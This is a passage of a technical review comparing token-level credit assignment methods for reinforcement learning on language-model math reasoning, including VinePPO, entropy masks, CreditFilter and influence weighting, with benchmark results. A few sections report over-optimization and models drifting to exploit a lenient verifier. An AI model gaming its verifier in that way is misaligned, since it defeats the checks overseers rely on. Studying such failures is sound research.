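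where p is the token's probability, H is the entropy at that position and α is 0.01. The score is positive when p is below α·e^(−H). Where the model is almost certain what comes next, the threshold is 1%. Where it is as uncertain as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens, the threshold is about 0.14%. In responses with positive advantage, tokens below the threshold lose part of their credit: one at a tenth of the threshold keeps 19%, and none keeps less than 10%. Penalties in failed responses stay as they are.

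Across four models and eight benchmarks, with three runs each, TACO's average accuracy was 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points higher than GRPO's. TACO also did better than Advantage Reweighting on the three models where Lou and colleagues compared them. When they trained for twice as long, GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 leveled off and then declined, while TACO's kept rising.

TACO's gain depends on which tokens it selects. On the smallest model, TACO averaged 31.7% and GRPO 28.6%, but reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens at the same rate and strength gave 27.0%. Removing the risky tokens' credit entirely gave 29.1%. TACO biases the update against rare tokens, some of which are useful, because it reduces their rewards but not their penalties. When Lou and colleagues raised α to 0.1, which flags many more tokens, performance fell early in training.

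### Penalties on nearly correct answers

Failed responses have the opposite problem, because equal credit penalizes the good steps they often contain. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) took one GRPO step on one question at a time, starting from the same model each time, and measured how the likelihood of the correct responses changed. The likelihood often rose very little, and for some questions it fell. It usually rose much more when they removed the penalties on wrong responses.

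The worst cases were questions where the failed responses were nearly right. In one, the task is to count the odd primes below 30. A failed response lists the primes correctly but ends its list of odd numbers at 27, so it leaves 29 out of the count and answers 8 instead of 9. Coupling means that penalizing its correct steps also penalizes the same steps in the correct responses.

Deng and colleagues' remedy, NTHR, scores each token of a failed response by its coupling to the tokens of the correct responses, and reduces the penalty on high-scoring tokens. In the primes example, these include "odd", "prime" and "intersection". In five comparisons with GRPO, on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, NTHR raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. The largest gain, on Qwen2.5-3B, came entirely from two small benchmarks. The model solved about five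 more problems on AMC, where its score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%, and one more on AIME. Its scores on MATH500 and Olympiad fell.

A smaller rise in the likelihood of correct responses isn't necessarily harmful. The rise is smaller partly because of the cancellation described above, which keeps shared text from gaining probability merely because it appeared in a correct answer. Training without penalties gave the largest likelihood increases for most questions, but its average accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was 39.8%, compared with 41.1% for GRPO. The penalties therefore help overall, even if some fall on the wrong tokens.

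### Separating updates by sign and uncertainty

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, examined reward sign and uncertainty together. They started from a limit similar to the one on the forking value. A next token cannot carry more information about the reward than the entropy at its position. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B four times, each time using only one kind of token: above-average or below-average entropy, from correct or wrong responses.

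Reinforcing the confident tokens of correct responses helped early but soon stopped helping. It needed 5.5 times as many steps as reinforcing the uncertain ones to reach the same accuracy on AIME 2024. It also greatly reduced the variety of the model's answers. With 256 attempts per problem, the resulting model solved fewer problems than the base model. Penalizing either confident or uncertain tokens preserved more variety, and penalizing the uncertain ones improved accuracy about 1.5 times as fast as penalizing the confident ones.

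The HAPO method gives uncertain tokens somewhat more credit and confident tokens somewhat less, without changing the credit's sign. At the tested settings, no token's credit changes by more than 10%. HAPO averaged 48.6% on six benchmarks, against 43.8% for GRPO and 47.2% for DAPO. On a smaller model, it averaged 57.0%, against 53.9% and 55.1%. Restoring ordinary credit to one kind of token at a time lowered HAPO's average most for uncertain tokens, to 47.2% in wrong responses and 47.4% in correct ones. For confident tokens, the average fell to 47.7% and 48.1%. These differences are small, and Meng and colleagues found that similarly mild weights helped about equally when they favoured opposite sets of tokens.

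## Are scores for intermediate steps worth their cost?

The weights discussed so far are indirect estimates of a token's importance, based on its probability, its entropy or its coupling to other tokens. Sampling can measure importance directly by stopping a response partway, having the model finish it several times, and counting the correct endings. Zhao and colleagues did this on a fixed set of responses to estimate forking values. Training with such estimates requires repeating the sampling for every response in every batch. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much it improves each update and how many ordinary updates the same compute would allow.

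### From continuations to credit

The procedure cuts a finished response into segments. At each cut the model samples k continuations, and the share that end correctly is the estimated probability of success from that point. Each segment's credit is the estimate at its end minus the estimate at its start, and every token in the segment gets that credit. The last segment needs no estimate at its end, because the verifier has already scored the response.

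Suppose a rectangle has a perimeter of 26 and is 3 longer than it is wide, and the question asks for its area. The correct answer is 40. One response goes wrong in its third segment, and with k = 4 the counts might be:

| Segment | Correct at its start | Correct at its end | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| writes 2(w + w + 3) = 26 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | +0.25 |
| solves for w = 5 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | +0.25 |
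| takes the length to be 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | −0.75 |
| gives the area as 10 | 1 of 4 | reward 0 | −0.25 |

The credits add up to −0.5, which is the reward of 0 minus the starting estimate of 0.5. If half the group's responses were correct, GRPO without its division by the standard deviation would give −0.5 to every token, including those in the correct equation.

Four continuations give a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.25 when the success probability is near 0.5, so the credit for the first segment could be pure chance. These errors average out over many responses. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) point out in *VinePPO* that the expected update is correct for any number of continuations, even one. Long segments make the update noisier without biasing it, since each token also gets credit for whatever else happened in its segment.

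### Why differences in value are a safe choice

Rewards for intermediate steps can change which behaviour earns the most reward. If every plausible step earned a point, a model could score higher by writing more steps. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes potential-based shaping, a form of extra reward that avoids this problem.

It starts from any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, which for a language model is a partial response. Moving from state s to state s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is a discount on later rewards. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, and then the extra rewards along a response collapse:

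Σₜ (Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = Φ(end) − Φ(prompt)

If every finished response has a potential of zero, the extra rewards for a response add up to −Φ(prompt). Raising the potential and then lowering it again therefore adds no net reward. Because the total is the same for all responses to a prompt, it shifts every policy's expected score by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best even if Φ is a poor estimate of progress.

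Using the estimated success probability as Φ gives exactly the credits in the table, once the final reward is added to the last segment. But the guarantee is about total reward, so it carries over directly when training credits each token with all the reward earned from that point on. That sum equals the final reward minus Φ at that point, so the estimate serves only as a baseline. Continuation methods instead credit each segment with only its own change in Φ, which is safe because estimates from fresh continuations are right on average. A learned estimate used this way adds its systematic errors to the update.

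### VinePPO and the trouble with critics

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that GRPO simplified, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the probability of success at every token. The critic is typically as large as the model itself. Kazemnejad and colleagues kept PPO but replaced the critic's predictions with estimates from nine continuations of each reasoning step. They split the reasoning into steps at line breaks and punctuation.

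They also compared both kinds of estimate with a reference value computed from 256 continuations per step, using a seven-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems. The critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the reference at most 65% of the time, while VinePPO's estimates were that close 70–90% of the time. At picking the best of five possible next steps, the critic did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors were also larger later in the response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it memorizes familiar openings and generalizes poorly to the more varied text that follows.

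VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger. Its test accuracy was also the highest at any given training accuracy, which suggests that better credit assignment improved generalization as well as the speed of fitting. However, Kazemnejad and colleagues gave each method the same number of training responses without counting VinePPO's continuations. The time savings are also relative to PPO, which trains a critic that GRPO doesn't have.

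### Segments, trees and Shapley values

Estimating a value at every step is wasteful when most steps change nothing. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cuts each response into segments by counting low-probability tokens, where the response could have gone another way. With a cut after every fifth such token and nine continuations per cut, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% on GSM8K, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. Cutting after every second such token was only slightly better, and cutting after every hundredth was much worse.

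Only part of that gain depends on continuations. The method also applies a mask that gives credit only to the low-probability tokens. Adding the mask to ordinary GRPO, without continuations, gave 53.6%, and using continuations without the mask gave 55.0%. With the mask in place, the continuations add about three points. The continuations improve the estimate of credit, while the mask reweights tokens in a way that changes the expected update.

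A second version wastes less of the extra sampling by also training on the continuations. It samples six openings of a response, six extensions of each opening, and six completions of each extension, for 216 complete responses that share much of their text. A segment's value is the average reward of the responses that contain it, and its credit is that value minus the average value of the other segments that start from the same text. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with this tree method scored 73.6% on MATH500 with a limit of 2,000 tokens, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%, so most of the gain came from reaching the answer in fewer tokens.

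The difference in value that a step makes depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a solution needs two facts, and neither raises the chance of success without the other. Whichever comes second gets all the credit. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages each contribution over all possible orders, which here gives each fact half the credit. *SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by rearranging a response's reasoning steps into alternative chains and measuring what each step adds. It also uses steps with zero credit to shorten the reasoning. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 11.6% and token savings of up to 18.1% across seven benchmarks, and SSVPO outperformed GRPO, DAPO, VinePPO and segment policy optimization. Four steps have 24 possible orders and ten have more than three million, so the compute needed for the estimates matters here too.

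### Scores from another model

A process reward model is trained on steps that people have labelled or on success rates measured beforehand, and can then score the steps of a new response in one pass, without sampling continuations. Zhang classes such models, along with critics, as proxies until someone has checked their scores against continuations or a similar intervention.

Singh and colleagues tested a frozen 7-billion-parameter process reward model in a three-seed pilot. When they used its scores as the reward, accuracy fell to 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for ordinary GRPO, and adding the outcome reward didn't prevent the collapse. When they used the scores only as a baseline subtracted from the final reward, accuracy stayed within a few tenths of a point of GRPO's. This fits the theory that a bad baseline adds noise but doesn't give the policy something to exploit, as a bad reward does.

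A general-purpose model can also do the scoring. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model to rate a solution on a 20-level scale, then averages the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Using these ratings as a dense reward in GRPO improved Qwen3-8B's sample efficiency on MATH by a factor of about 1.1. That figure doesn't include the compute needed to run the scoring model, which could easily cancel out so small a gain.

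Continuations need no second model, but they require a way to restart from the middle. For text, this means feeding the partial response back in, which Zhang notes can add some noise compared with resuming the exact computation. For an agent that has edited files or bought something on a website, the environment also has to return to its earlier state.

### Counting every token

Singh and colleagues tested whether dense rewards still help when every method has the same compute budget. Their 1,668 runs cover six models and dozens of studies. They fixed each study's hypotheses and main comparisons before running it. The dense-reward comparisons at matched compute use four Qwen models of up to four billion parameters, mostly Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two Llama models appear only in experiments on choosing prompts.

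The continuation-based reward uses five fixed cuts and adds each segment's credit to the GRPO advantage. If the cuts are evenly spaced, a continuation is on average about half as long as the response, so four continuations at each of five cuts produce about ten times as many tokens as the response. In the experiments, continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. On the same token budget, training ran for 584 updates with plain GRPO and 50 with the continuation-based reward.

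In the first comparison, over five seeds, the reward scored 1.5 percentage points above GRPO after the same number of updates but 14.3 points below it after the same number of tokens. A follow-up with twelve new seeds varied the number of continuations. The table gives the difference from GRPO in percentage points.

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
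|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The gap is smaller in training time because hardware can generate continuations in large batches and the model never trains on them. The comparisons at equal updates and equal training time were exploratory, but the deficits at equal tokens are too large and consistent to be chance. At equal tokens, the reward with four continuations also trailed by 8 to 10 points on three Qwen3 models and by 9.8 on GSM8K. Using fewer continuations helps because their sampling noise accounts for only about 4% of the update's mean square, so extra continuations add little.

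The 14.3-point deficit probably overstates the weakness of dense credit in general. That study limited responses to 380 tokens, and 73% of the initial responses hit the limit, so much of what the models learned was to finish in time. In the follow-up, GRPO cut the share of unfinished responses to 22%, while the reward with four continuations, which had a twelfth as many updates, cut it only to 67%. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens shrank to 6.6 points.

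Equal-time comparisons that end when the faster method has spent its tokens could also be unfair to that method. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another preregistered study with the longer limit, which gave every variant as much training time as GRPO needed to use its budget. None of the four variants beat GRPO. The reward was 3.3 points lower than GRPO's with four continuations per cut and 1.1 points lower with one. The confidence interval for one continuation ran from 2.8 points lower to 0.5 higher, so that result is compatible with no difference. A variant modeled on VinePPO also scored 1.1 points lower than GRPO. One that trained on its own continuations scored 5.2 points lower, because the extra training took 78% of its time.

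A lightweight critic came closest to justifying its added compute. It used linear regression to predict the success probability from the model's internal activations, so it needed no continuations. Over 24 seeds at equal tokens, accuracy was 0.4 points below GRPO when segments were credited with the change in the critic's prediction, and 0.7 points above GRPO when the prediction was used as a baseline. However, the critic added almost a quarter to training time, and at equal time both versions were less accurate than GRPO.

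Predicted success was more useful for choosing which problems to train on. Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate problems per update and trained mainly on those with a predicted success rate closest to one half, where GRPO groups are most likely to contain both right and wrong answers. For the same number of tokens, this raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 1.7 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B's by 0.8, but none of the other four models improved significantly with the same training problems. These gains are modest compared with ordinary tuning, since GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of them.

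### A well-aligned reward that does harm

Researchers can vet a dense reward with little compute by checking whether its update points in the direction that improves accuracy. Singh and colleagues found that a reward can pass this test and still ruin training. In a separate study, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 32 updates with continuation-based credit multiplied by a weight. At weights from 0.25 to 1, the results were equivalent to GRPO's within three points over 14 seeds. At a weight of 5, final accuracy was 12.4 points below GRPO's over eight seeds.

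The test takes the dense reward's update and an independent estimate of the accuracy gradient, and removes from each the part that reweighting whole responses could produce. It then computes the cosine between the remainders, which is 1 when they point the same way. The cosine averaged 0.84 in the strictest checks. In the heavily weighted run, it stayed above 0.96 while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Meanwhile, token entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, and the KL divergence from the starting model reached about 30 times that of the lightly weighted runs. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of over-optimization.

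The cosine doesn't measure the size of a step, and this one also leaves out part of the step's direction. The study centred the credits within each response by subtracting the same number from every token's credit. The cosine can't detect this change, which lies entirely in the part the test removes, but centring means the credits no longer have the same average effect as plain differences in value. The heavily weighted runs also rescaled the credits differently, so their failure isn't evidence against plain value differences at an ordinary weight.

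### Drift under a lenient verifier

The lenient verifier, which accepted unboxed answers, caused problems even when every token in a response received equal credit. Singh and colleagues said a model had drifted if it scored more than ten points higher under the lenient verifier than under the strict one. With Qwen3-0.6B at twice the usual learning rate, 49 of 408 evaluations of ordinary GRPO showed drift. In an early experiment that rewarded short correct answers, two of three Qwen3-4B runs largely stopped boxing their answers. Their accuracy was 16.5% and 7.7% under the strict verifier but stayed high under the lenient one.

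Continuation-based credit didn't cause this drift. No run in the study of one, two and four continuations drifted, although those models had trained for at most 163 updates, which left little time for drift. Two of the 24 runs that used changes in the critic's prediction as credit drifted, too few to attribute the drift to the critic. After Singh and colleagues retrained the affected setups with the strict verifier, none of 2,196 evaluations showed drift.

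### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about what to hold equal. VinePPO's comparisons give every method eight passes over the training problems. In the first matched-compute study, GRPO had also made about eight passes over its 562 problems by the end of the token budget, but training with the four-continuation reward hadn't completed one. VinePPO's comparison is more relevant when good problems are scarce and compute is plentiful, while Singh and colleagues' is more relevant when compute is the limit.

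Sample reuse may explain even more. Kazemnejad and colleagues took 16 optimizer steps on each batch of responses for both VinePPO and GRPO, while Singh and colleagues normally took one. When Singh and colleagues tried four in a three-seed pilot, the accuracy of the continuation-based reward at equal tokens rose from 26.0% to 33.7%, while GRPO's fell from 40.8% to 34.9%, so the gap almost closed. Continuations are more worth their compute when each batch is used for many steps. This might also be why VinePPO's accuracy per hour improved as the number of continuations rose from one to nine, the reverse of what Singh and colleagues found. Still, GRPO with one step per batch had the best result in the pilot, so a baseline that reuses its samples may be weak.

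The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Guo and colleagues, who compared their methods with GRPO at equal training time and found that their methods did clearly better. But only their methods used the mask, which alone recovered 7.9 of the 11 points on GSM8K. A comparison with masked GRPO at equal time would separate the effect of the mask from that of the intermediate scores. Singh and colleagues adapted the published methods instead of reproducing them. They cut at fixed positions, used at most four continuations where VinePPO uses nine, and replaced the three-level tree with a single level of branches. Better-placed cuts could give better results with the same number of tokens.

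The effect of model size on this balance is unclear. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments, a VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as a PPO iteration on the 1.1-billion-parameter model but only twice as long on the seven-billion one. Yet VinePPO's overall time saving fell from a factor of 3.0 on the smaller model to 1.51 on the larger. Singh and colleagues tested dense credit on a seven-billion-parameter model only at equal numbers of updates, and no setting beat the average gain of outcome-only training in 43 runs.

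The larger gap is in response length. Equal credit spreads one score across every token, so locating the mistake should help more in a solution of 30,000 tokens than in one of 380 or 768. But longer solutions also require longer continuations, and a method that samples from every reasoning step needs more of them. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their long-response experiments because they considered it impractical at that length. Keeping the number of cuts fixed would limit the computation, but with five cuts each segment would be 5,000 tokens long, and a score for the whole segment would do little to identify which tokens mattered.

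## How can tokens be weighted by uncertainty or influence?

A cheaper alternative to sampling continuations is to keep the outcome reward and change only how its advantage is spread. If A is the advantage of the whole response, token t gets the credit

cₜ = wₜ · A

The weight wₜ is never negative, so it never penalizes a token in a correct response or rewards one in a failed response. Some methods derive the weights from the next-token probabilities, which training computes anyway. Others estimate how much each token influences the final answer. All of these methods change the expected update, so only experiments can show whether they help.

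### Training on the most uncertain fifth

The best-known rule is a mask based on token entropy. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed the entropy at more than a million positions in Qwen3-8B's answers to AIME problems:

H = −Σₓ π(x) log π(x)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split between two tokens. More than half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. The highest-entropy words were mostly connectives and openers such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", while the lowest-entropy tokens were word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas.

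Wang and colleagues added a mask to DAPO that gives a token a weight of 1 if its entropy is among the top 20% in the batch and 0 otherwise. This weighting is based on the assumption that uncertain tokens are where the reasoning can branch, and that the model can learn without updates on the rest. They compared average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | DAPO | With mask | Gain | Gain on AIME 2025 | Increase in answer length |
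|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | +3.0 | +4.8 | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | +4.1 | +11.0 | 24% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the smallest model lacks the capacity to benefit from more exploration. That may be right, but three models from one family are weak evidence for a scaling trend.

The exact cutoff made little difference. On the 8B model, training on the most uncertain 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens gave similar accuracy, and on the larger models 10% was only slightly worse than 20%. Training the 8B model on only the least uncertain 80% lowered accuracy substantially. So the uncertain tokens are necessary, and on this model they are roughly sufficient.

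Llama-3.1-8B was a poor test of the mask because DAPO failed on it even without the mask. The base model solved about 1% of the training problems and soon began repeating words. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B and restarted reinforcement learning from there. This time the mask did better than plain DAPO, but both scored low on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing than those on Qwen3.

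### Ranking tokens within each response

A threshold for the whole batch also changes how much credit each response gets. Suppose a batch contains a confident correct response of 100 tokens and a rambling wrong one of 900. The top 20% is 200 tokens, and all of them may be in the wrong response, in which case the correct response gets no reinforcement. Applying the threshold separately to each response keeps 20 tokens of the correct one and 180 of the wrong one.

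CreditFilter, the method that Zhao and colleagues built on their measurements of forking value, ranks tokens within each response. Let q be a token's entropy rank divided by the length of the response, so that q is near 0 for the most uncertain token and 1 for the most certain. The weight is

w(q) = max(2^(−q/λ), ε)

In correct responses, λ is 0.10, so the weight halves with every 10% of the ranking until it reaches a floor ε of 0.1. In wrong responses, λ is 0.14 and there is no floor. The average weight is about 0.2 in both cases.

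The shape of the weighting comes from finding the weight w that brings w · A closest, in mean squared error, to the token's true advantage. Under an assumption about how ranks relate to outcomes, this weight is roughly proportional to the average forking value at the token's rank. CreditFilter uses the fork probability instead, treating the consequence of a fork as constant.

Two other parts stabilize training. Difficulty damping multiplies positive advantages by the share of the group's responses that were wrong, so success on an easy problem counts for less. A fallback gradually restores equal credit as the batch's average entropy rises from 1.5 to 3.

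Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with three different orders of the training problems. On average, CreditFilter scored 7.7 percentage points above DAPO on MATH500, 10.5 on AIME 2024 and 9.1 on AIME 2025. The differences varied widely across the three orders. On MATH500 they were +4.6, −2.7 and +21.2 points, and the last was so large because that DAPO run reached only 66%. On both AIME sets, CreditFilter scored higher with every order, by 2.3 to 19.7 points.

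CreditFilter's responses are longer, so it trained on about twice as many tokens as DAPO. When Zhao and colleagues continued the first DAPO run until it had used about as many tokens as an earlier CreditFilter checkpoint, CreditFilter led by 2.1, 4.3 and 4.6 points on the three test sets, about half its lead when the same two runs were compared at equal steps. At test time, a majority vote over three DAPO answers used more tokens than one CreditFilter answer but was still less accurate on all three sets.

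### Which parts of CreditFilter matter

The table shows percent accuracy for single runs with the same order of training problems. The last two variants apply the 20% mask to plain DAPO, without damping or the fallback.

| Variant | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreditFilter | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| DAPO | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Rank across the batch | 82.6 | 26.4 | 19.4 |
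| Random rank | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| Reversed rank | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| Top 20% of each response instead of the exponential | 85.4 | 38.0 | 28.0 |
| Both values of λ doubled | 72.2 | 21.8 | 19.0 |
| No damping | 79.2 | 30.4 | 22.8 |
| Damping without token weights | 71.3 | 16.8 | 13.8 |
| DAPO with mask, cut across the batch | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| DAPO with mask, cut within each response | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |

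Ranking tokens within each response adds 5 to 8 points with CreditFilter's weights and 8 to 13 with the plain mask. Ranking them by uncertainty also matters, since random ranks lose most of the gain on the AIME sets and reversed ranks do far worse than DAPO.

The accuracy results give weaker support for the exponential shape. Over three runs each, a plain 20% cut within each response scored slightly higher than the exponential on both AIME sets and lower on MATH500, with large variation between runs. The exponential's clearer advantage is that its responses are shorter and more of them finish. On AIME 2024, 4.6% of its responses hit the length limit without an answer, compared with 12.1% for the plain cut. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the floor, which keeps a small update on the tokens that end a correct response.

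The forking value also predicts these results poorly. Zhao and colleagues scored how closely each set of weights follows the measured forking values, where 1 is a perfect match. The doubled λ scored 0.57 in correct responses and 0.48 in wrong ones, while the plain cut scored 0.40 and 0.51. By this measure the doubled λ should do at least about as well, yet its accuracy was 9 to 16 points lower. Either matching the forking value isn't what makes the weights work, or the run with doubled λ was unlucky, which is quite possible because DAPO's own scores on MATH500 differed by almost 20 points between runs.

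### Larger changes in behaviour from each update

Concentrating credit on some tokens can also make updates change a model's token probabilities more. Zhao and colleagues took three checkpoints from the CreditFilter run and trained each for five more steps, once with the token weights and once with equal weights. The weighted updates changed the token probabilities 1.4 to 2.3 times as much, measured by KL divergence, although they changed the parameters no more than the equal-weight updates did. When training started from a DAPO checkpoint, the ratio was 0.86, so the effect depends on the model's earlier training.

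The movement spread beyond the tokens with the most credit. The most uncertain fifth of tokens accounted for 24–36% of it with the token weights and 29–37% without them. A mask therefore limits which tokens contribute to the update, but the update can still change the others.

### Close calls between two tokens

Entropy can be high even when one token is far more likely than any other. If one token has a probability of 61% and 39 others have 1% each, the entropy is 2.1 nats. An almost even choice between two tokens, at 55% and 45%, has an entropy of only 0.69 nats.

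Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use the gap between the two most likely tokens instead, M = p₁ − p₂. A score h is 0 when the gap is 0.9 or more, 1 when it is 0.3 or less, and linear in between. The weight is then

w = 4^h / mean of 4^h, in responses with positive advantage
w = 4^(−h) / mean of 4^(−h), in responses with negative advantage

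Dividing by the mean over the response keeps the average credit equal to A. In failed responses, close calls get the smallest share of the penalty, whereas CreditFilter gives uncertain tokens the largest share. Liu and colleagues suggest that penalizing close calls might remove the points where new reasoning steps begin and so shorten answers.

Over five training sets, the margin weights raised MiniCPM5-2B-Base's average accuracy on six competition benchmarks from 29.4% with GRPO to 36.0% (the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 4.1 to 9.0 points). Over three training sets, they raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average from 23.0% to 27.8%. Accuracy was higher with the margin weights in all eight pairs of runs, although the Qwen gain wasn't statistically significant by a t-test across its three pairs (p = 0.083).

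The MiniCPM answers were also 2.7 times as long on average. The two largest gains came from the pairs in which GRPO's answers had shrunk to 652 and 831 tokens, so the weights may have helped mainly by keeping answers from shrinking. Liu and colleagues didn't test random or entropy-based scores with the same formula, so it isn't clear that the margin itself matters.

### Influence on the final answer

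A token can be confident and still matter to the answer, like a digit in a calculation. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, therefore measure influence by replacing one token at a time with a blank padding token. If P is the model's distribution over the final answer and P₋ₜ is the distribution with token t blanked out, the token's influence is

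Iₜ = KL(P ‖ P₋ₜ)

A standard inequality implies that blanking out a token changes the probability of any set of answers, including the ones the verifier accepts, by at most √(Iₜ/2), where Iₜ is the token's influence. An influence of 0.02 thus allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. A token with high influence may still have no effect on the probability of an accepted answer, because blanking it out may only shift probability from one wrong answer to another.

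This version, OAR-P, needs a forward pass for every token. A faster version, OAR-G, adds a little noise to the vectors that represent the tokens and uses one backward pass to estimate how sensitive the answer is to each of them. Both versions take logarithms and rescale the influences within a response to Î, between 0 and 1. The weight, before normalization to an average of 1, is

w = Î/τ if Î is below the threshold τ
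w = 1 + β(Î − τ)/(1 − τ) otherwise

In the main experiments, τ is 0.4 and β is 2. The table gives the average, in percent, of eight scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| random | 51.1 | 56.8 |
| entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 |

The random-weight control shows that unequal credit alone doesn't produce the gain. But OAR-P's updates took 4.2 times as long per token as GRPO's, and OAR-G's took 1.4 times as long. The results also depend on the threshold τ. On MATH500, OAR-G scored 78.1% with τ at 0.3 but 74.2% with τ at 0.7, which is below GRPO's 75.8%. When OAR-G boosted influential tokens without reducing the others, training became unstable and the score fell to 61.3%.

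Li and colleagues also tested whether influence identifies the tokens that matter. In 500 responses, they replaced each token with the model's second choice, completed the response from there, and noted whether a correct answer became wrong. Both versions of OAR identified the tokens whose replacement had this effect much better than entropy did. However, the test counts a confident token as critical even if the model would almost never choose the alternative. Such a token has a small forking value, so entropy was bound to do poorly on this test.

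Blanking out a token also differs from resampling after it, because the rest of the response stays in place. If the model names a method and then carries it out, the later text still shows the method when the word naming it is blanked out. The measure therefore tends to give more weight to the numbers from which the model directly takes its answer than to the choices that led to them.

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization*, blank out whole spans of reasoning and give more weight to spans whose removal lowers the probability of the answer. On GSM8K, three Qwen and Llama models performed better with this weighting than with equal credit, and inverting the weights hurt performance.

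### Saliency from a single backward pass

GRAIL computes influence without noise or blanking. Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, take the negative log-probability L of the answer the model gave and differentiate it with respect to eₜ, the input vector of token t:

sₜ = ‖ ∂L/∂eₜ ⊙ eₜ ‖

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. GRAIL sets each token's weight to 1 + 0.5z, limited to between 0.5 and 5, where z is the number of standard deviations by which log sₜ exceeds its average over the response. The method assumes that the effect of a tiny change in a token's vector predicts the effect of replacing the token with another. Tokens at the start and end of the reasoning get high weights almost regardless of content, because later tokens attend to the opening and the ending directly precedes the answer. A separate rule gives tokens inside the final answer the maximum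 weight.

Across five models and six benchmarks, GRAIL averaged 3.6 points more than GRPO. The largest gain was 4.3 points on Qwen3-8B, but that figure comes from a version that applies the weights only to wrong responses:

| Responses with GRAIL weights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none (GRPO) | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| all | 58.2 | 58.8 |
| only correct | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| only wrong | 58.9 | 62.0 |

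If Pala and colleagues chose this version based on its scores on the same benchmarks, that choice inflates the gain. The scores are also noisy because they come from one training seed and three samples per problem. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.8%, which is ten more correct answers out of 90. Those ten answers account for over two-fifths of its average gain.

### Sensitivity as a reason for less credit

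Weighting by counterfactual sensitivity treats some of the same tokens in the opposite way. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) tells the model that a finished solution is correct and brilliant, and separately that it is wrong and terrible. It then measures how much each message changes the log-probability of every token in the solution. A token's sensitivity s is the larger of the two changes.

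Numbers and operators barely respond to either message. The tokens that respond most are words like "But", "So" and "Wait", and usually they shift in the same direction whether the message is praise or criticism. He and colleagues conclude that sensitivity mostly marks replaceable wording and reduce the credit of sensitive tokens:

w = 1 − 0.2 · (1 − e^(−10(s − 0.05))) for s ≥ 0.05, and 1 otherwise

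The method then divides the weights by their average. Compared with GRPO, it raised average accuracy on five competition benchmarks from 49.0% to 53.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 71.2% to 73.3% for Qwen3-4B.

These are large gains for such a small change. In a sample of 400 responses, only about a sixth of the tokens were above the threshold, and none lost more than a fifth of its weight before normalization. The other tokens gained at most 4%. Increasing the weight of sensitive tokens by up to a fifth also beat GRPO, though by less. Training collapsed when the maximum reduction was half or more, so even replaceable words seem to need regular updates.

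### Three rules applied to one response

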